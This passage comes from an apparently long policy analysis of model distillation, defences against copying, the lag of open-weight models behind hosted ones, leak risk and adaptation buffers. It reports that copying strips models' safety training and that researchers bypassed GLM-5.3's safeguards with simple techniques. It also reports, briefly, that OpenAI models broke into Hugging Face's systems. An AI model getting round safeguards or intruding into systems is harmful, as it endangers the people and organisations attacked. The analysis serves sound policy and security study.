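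Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The technical evidence fits the second view better. Distillation can give a developer a valuable head start, but the developer still has to build a strong model to train and carry out the reinforcement learning. Even Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accepted in a White House memo that copiers don't reproduce the full abilities of American models. He was concerned that they can sell something similar for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But a copy that falls short of the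 original can still be dangerous if it is good enough at a harmful task.

### Why developers can't easily sell answers and keep the ability secret

Honest customers and copiers often want the same answers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks a model for a proof. A rival could send the same request to collect training data. If the developer leaves out some steps, the proof becomes less useful to both, and the mathematician may switch to another company's model.

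Developers have therefore looked for changes that would hurt a student model more than a human reader. The most common is to hide the model's full reasoning and show a summary. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They gave each model's summaries and answers to a weak open model, which filled in the missing steps, and trained a student on the result. In the Claude and GPT tests, where they could also obtain the full reasoning, students trained on the filled-in steps performed similarly after reinforcement learning to students trained on the full reasoning. The invented steps didn't have to match the teacher's real ones to be useful for training.

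Another defence, antidistillation sampling, subtly changes the teacher's choice of words to make its answers less useful as training data. It worked when Javaheri and colleagues tested students straight after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, students trained on lightly or moderately altered answers had almost caught up with those trained on unaltered ones. Even the light version cut the teacher's performance by 10 percent, which is probably more than paying customers would accept.

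Copiers can also choose what to learn from. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) let students give more weight to the most useful answers. Some of the spoiled answers just repeated a word such as "raiding", so a student lost nothing by ignoring them. This selectivity raised students' accuracy by roughly half. For example, a defence that held a copier to 20 percent accuracy in a standard test might let a selective copier reach 30 percent. The leading defence also multiplied the teacher's computing time by about 2.9, and Allouah and colleagues' alternative multiplied it by about 1.6.

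*DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine versions of several defences on three tests, and only one of the 27 combinations made a large difference. When the teacher's answers left out the reasoning, the student's effectiveness on a maths test fell to 46 percent of its undefended level. In the other 26 combinations, it stayed between 93 and 103 percent. The copier in this study did not try to get around the defences, so even these results may overstate the protection they give.

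A newer defence is to corrupt the style of the answers. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), this still worked after an older program had paraphrased the answers, but a serious copier would more likely clean up the text with a modern language model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that attackers in other areas of machine learning have often broken defences that had only been tested against opponents who could not adapt. It recommends judging each defence against a stated number of requests, a stated number of different prompts and a particular API.

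Most of these experiments used small models and maths problems, so they don't show how well the defences would work for a leading model. But the basic difficulty applies to models of any size, because any answer that explains something well to a person is also likely to be good training data.

Two other approaches look more promising. A developer can search for suspicious patterns across many requests, as Anthropic does. Javaheri and colleagues think current systems mostly detect copying campaigns after they have happened, and that stopping them in progress will be hard when copiers spread requests over many accounts and locations. Anthropic also shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies, which should help when a copier uses several services at once.

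A developer can also make its model refuse requests in a particularly dangerous field. Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking requests reportedly stopped a rival from using its answers to improve another model's hacking skills. Such refusals hinder legitimate security researchers somewhat but have very little effect on most customers. They matter more for safety than general protection against copying does, because a rival that learns Claude's programming style is mainly a commercial problem. The safeguards do not cover restricted versions such as Mythos 5.

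### Does safety training survive the copying?

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a distilled model learns from the answers in its training data, and a copier who wants programming skills has no reason to include thousands of refusals to help with weapons. The copy also lacks the host's filters, which run on the host's servers.

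*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes training a general Llama model on answers from Meditron, a medical model. In a test with 50 harmful medical prompts, the resulting copy was less safe than both Meditron and the original Llama model.

| Model | Unsafe answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 23 |
| Meditron, the teacher | 33 |
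| Llama model trained on Meditron's answers | 43 |

The teacher gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to the safety training of a careful teacher. It is better evidence that copying can damage the safety training a student already has. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same problem in several families of models, even when the training data consisted of harmless tasks. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning skills but not the unstated limits that had kept the teacher's answers safe.

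A student model can still acquire a teacher's hidden traits, even from data unrelated to those traits. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) discusses this 2025 finding, which researchers call subliminal learning. A developer can't rely on the effect to carry its safeguards over to the student, and the effect could equally pass on a fault.

Whoever copies a model can also add safety training, but they will decide what counts as safe. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer users away from those subjects.

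## How much time does hosted access buy, and what is it worth?

Hosting no longer controls access to an ability once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. A rival copying the ability doesn't immediately end that control, because the rival may keep its own model hosted too. The catch-up lag is the time between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. This lag limits how long hosting can keep an ability scarce, however well the host guards its own weights.

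Recent estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months. They vary partly because the lag differs between skills and partly because of how researchers measure it.

### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A graph of the best closed and best open-weight scores over time has two rising lines. The vertical distance between them is the gap in ability on a given day, and the horizontal distance is the lag.

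In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it reported as about three. The 90 percent interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and individual cases varied even more. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

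For its next estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.

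The average lag by this method was four months. The test is lenient, since an open-weight model can score lower in up to 95 percent of the samples and still pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

The increase from three months to four isn't good evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, and the interval around the first estimate already included four months.

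### Why other measurements differ

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different composite score and measured the lag in days. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release day gives the smallest figure.

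The choice of benchmark matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first to pass several of these scores on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open-weight model to pass them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. The current lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private benchmarks.

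This is probably because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on public questions, or on very similar problems. But the private results also have two faults that would make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private tests often have an outside company host the open-weight model, and a poor set-up can lower its score. OpenAI also funded one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems.

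Researchers also disagree about whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, they took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since.

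Both findings can be true, because the first model of an era may become easier to match while its successors pull further ahead. But a halving trend based on three eras is weak evidence about a fourth. Cloutier and colleagues also say they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That seems unlikely while open-weight developers still learn partly from closed models' answers, so the difference in doubling times is probably temporary or a product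 of sparse data.

### The lag in hacking ability

A general score can hide a longer or shorter lag in the skills that matter most for safety. Cyberattack skills have the best data.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

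In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported Epoch AI's figure for the next model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind it:

| Model | Date | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
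| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The lag of six to seven months is measured to October. Measured to the release of the weights, around the end of August, it was roughly four to six months, which is close to AISI's range.

Anthropic's researchers describe a smaller gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that models with similar capabilities had arrived. Using simple techniques, they also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restricted access, so its view of how dangerous GLM-5.3 is deserves some caution, but its timing estimate fits the independent ones.

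SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that GLM-5.2 had undercut the case for restricting Mythos even earlier, by matching it at finding bugs. But finding a bug is only one step in an attack. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. So one hacking skill can spread within about two months, while the ability to carry out a whole attack takes longer.

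### What the lag leaves out

All these measurements start when a developer releases or announces a closed model, but the developer has the model before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it took 114 days to put a model of that class on general sale as Fable 5. Adding that to a four-month lag gives nearly eight months between the end of training and the first open-weight equivalent.

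Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results, and notes that leading developers don't always release their best models. The lag behind unreleased models could be much longer, but outsiders can't measure it.

The lag also depends on rivals continuing to publish their weights, which they may not do. Alibaba and Meta are known for open releases, but Epoch AI's data list some of the strong models from such companies, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, as available only through an API. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the lag that day could have been almost twice as long.

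Governments could also lengthen the time that hosted access buys. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. By September, according to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. An American ban would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, though it could discourage American companies from hosting or using them.

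### Will a rival or a leak come first?

Fourteen lab-years without a known theft imply an average leak rate of about 3.6 percent a year for each developer under the Jeffreys prior, and an upper bound of about 21 percent. If the leak rate is r a year and the lag is L months, the chance of a public leak before an open-weight model catches up is:

1 − exp(−rL/12)

| Catch-up lag | One developer, 3.6% a year | One developer, 21% a year | Any of three developers, 21% a year each |
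|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.6% | 3% | 10% |
| 4 months | 1% | 7% | 19% |
| 7 months | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 10 months | 3% | 16% | 41% |
| 24 months | 7% | 34% | 72% |

If open-weight models trail hosted ones by four months, the chance that a hosted model leaks publicly in that time is about 1 percent at the lower rate and 7 percent at the upper. So an open-weight rival will usually end a hosted model's exclusivity before a public leak does. Even if thieves published models as often as hackers broke the locks on game consoles and similar devices, the chance would be only 37 percent.

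The last column matters when several developers have equally capable models, because a leak from any one of them is enough to release that capability. Its figures are based on the assumption that leaks from the three developers are independent.

The comparison covers only leaks that become public, so it can't show how soon a government might steal a model and keep the theft secret. A government that stole a model on release day would have it about four months before an open-weight equivalent came out, and one that stole it just after training ended could have it nearly eight months before.

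The prospect of rivals catching up also offers little reassurance about a model that its developer uses only internally. Rivals may be far behind it, which makes it more valuable to steal and more dangerous to lose, and it could easily leak before they catch up.

Finally, the lag may widen. AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The leading closed models have since improved again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. At the upper leak rate, a two-year lag would give each developer about a one-in-three chance of a leak before anyone caught up.

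### Adaptation buffers

If an ability will spread within months anyway, the value of hosting depends on what people do during the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating this delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced model can do at the time, while a fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. A government can try to limit who builds the largest models, because that takes an enormous computing cluster, but it can't expect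 to contain a fixed ability for long once a model with that ability can run on an ordinary computer.

She compares this with an imaginary world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch just a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests how fast this can happen with AI. In August 2025 the group found that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less.

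In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can build something better (the performance effect). Large developers therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first and can warn everyone else, though they can't keep those abilities to themselves.

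Toner thinks that using the newest model to defend against attackers with older ones will work only in some cases. A better model doesn't make a hospital safer until someone changes the hospital's systems. She would also use the buffer for broader measures, such as training infrastructure companies, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

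Toner suggests that developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, as they already do by keeping new models private for a time, and by forecasting the ability earlier. In her view, the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun in 2025, when OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

Buffers can also end without warning. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, cites work by Niels Provos that suggests this could happen. Provos got hacking results close to those of the leading models by adding a harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. A better harness can improve every copy of a downloaded model without changing its weights.

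### Is four months enough?

Mythos Preview provided a real test of an adaptation buffer. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's restricted release let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Fixing them proved much slower. Aspen Digital describes what happened when Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects:

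| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,587 |
| Serious ones reported to the projects' maintainers | About 530 |
| Serious ones fixed | 75 |

When Mythos Preview had been out for 45 days, maintainers would have needed another nine months at their average pace so far to fix the bugs they already knew about. The pace probably improved, since many reports were recent, but several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Mozilla's well-staffed Firefox team fixed 271 flaws within about two weeks.

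Even a quick fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their computers. In October, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix quickly can therefore help attackers too, unless users get the update just as quickly.

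Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open-weight models also help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replied that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The evidence from spring 2026 supports both arguments. Good tools greatly helped a capable team but did much less for volunteers who had nobody to write the fixes.

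### What does one more model add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) doubt that delaying a model's spread is always worthwhile. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, other software or closed models. The researchers ask anyone who claims a danger to specify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence that open models increase that risk, and consider how hard the added risk would be to defend against. They found that most studies of misuse at the time had not done this.

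By this standard, how much a leak matters depends on when it happens. A leak of a hosted model's weights on the day of its release could add a great deal of risk, but a leak the day after an equally capable open-weight model came out would add very little. Epoch AI's Firefox result is the kind of evidence Kapoor and colleagues wanted, but it would be more useful alongside the cost of hiring a human to build the same attack, or of using a stolen account on a closed model.

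One weakness of marginal risk is that each new open-weight model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no single release provides a good reason to stop, even if the total increase over two years is large. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed starting date, as well as with its predecessor, would reduce this problem.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. If organisations do change slowly, attackers may also need longer than the catch-up lag to make full use of a new model. But a criminal gang is much smaller than a national health service, so slow change probably hurts defenders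 more.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more fatalistic, arguing that governments rarely act before a disaster but react strongly to the first one. It argues that AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so early harms would be limited and would prompt a ban on dangerous open models. The essay acknowledges the main objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that a large attack may come before any small one. A ban would also come too late for weights already on thousands of hard drives, which is why AISI calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model persistent and irreversible.

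### Securing weights against states

Toner wrote partly in response to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. They proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner doesn't object to any of these measures individually, but thinks pursuing them without an end date would require more and more surveillance and still fail.

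Her objection has much less force against people who want to protect weights from rival governments. They mainly want to keep the newest models from a few powerful states, so the developer has to protect each model only until it is no longer ahead of what those states could build or download.

They disagree about the value of a few months' lead. If leading models are mostly better chatbots and programmers, a state that steals one saves some money and a little time. But if the models can do much of the work of developing their successors, a state could use a stolen one to speed up its own research, and a lead of a few months might grow. This is why advocates of RAND's highest security level worry that AI might automate AI research before any developer reaches that level.

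### Why dangerous abilities are not like new games

A game's publisher loses almost nothing if the game is cracked after twelve weeks, so a catch-up lag of four months would protect nearly all of a typical game's sales. It also protects much of a leading model's commercial value, because customers pay most for the newest model and the developer will probably have replaced that model within four months.

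A dangerous ability doesn't fade in the same way. Suppose misuse of a new ability would cause the same harm every month for five years, and nobody finds a defence. Delaying it by four months would avoid only 4 of the 60 months of harm, about 7 percent.

The delay is worth much more if defenders use it. The important figure is then the time between the spread of the ability and the completion of the defence:

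| Time defenders need | Exposed with a 4-month lag | Exposed with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| No defence exists | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

With these illustrative times, three extra months of lag can spare people up to three months of exposure, and can prevent exposure entirely if defenders need no more than seven months in total. The extra lag makes little or no difference to how long people are exposed if they have already finished their defences or have none to build.

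A software attack loses value as people install fixes, so hacking resembles game sales more than biological weapons do. Instructions for making a pathogen could stay useful for years, until there is a vaccine or some other defence. The four-month lag therefore provides a lot of protection for a well-maintained browser but very little against a new disease.

A developer has good business reasons to guard a new model, but those reasons weaken once it has a better one to sell. The public still needs the developer to guard the old model if that model has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has matched.

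### What developers and regulators can do with the time

Each position in this dispute leads to different priorities:

| Main concern | Developer's priority | Regulator's priority |
|---|---|---|
| Making use of adaptation buffers | Warn defenders early and give them access | Pay for defences and track the lag |
| Marginal risk | Restrict abilities that people can't get elsewhere | Require comparisons with existing tools |
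| Theft by states | Protect unreleased models first | Set security standards for all leading developers |

All three suggest matching security to how far a model is ahead of the open alternatives, not to its size or price. A developer should guard a model most closely from the end of training until an open-weight equivalent appears. After that, the developer can move its best protection to the next model, unless the old one still has a dangerous ability that nobody else has published. To apply this rule, regulators would need to monitor open-weight models and get regular measurements of how far they lag on each dangerous skill. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers only certain closed models, according to The Next Web.

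A plan for after a leak should assume that the buffer has ended early. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked on 22 May, about 455 serious bugs known to maintainers would still have been open to attack, along with more than 1,000 that Anthropic had confirmed but not yet reported. The plan should rank such bugs in advance, name the people to call, list the systems to disconnect until someone can fix them, and set a deadline for telling the government. Fireworks AI took 34 days to disclose that an intruder had reached customers' models, and a similar delay would use up more than a quarter of a four-month buffer.

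Developers have already tried giving defenders access first. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview nine weeks before Fable 5 went on general sale, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could no longer control how people used or modified the model.

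Who should count as a defender is also disputed. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source programmers, not controlled by a few companies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. A developer that restricts a hacking model therefore needs a quick way to approve victims of an attack, including those not already on its list of partners.

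Access to a model is not enough to fix software. Just Security reports that Anthropic set aside $100 million in Mythos usage credits for its programme and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can help people find bugs and write fixes, but by late May open-source projects were short of people to check and install those fixes. A larger share of the money could have gone to these projects.
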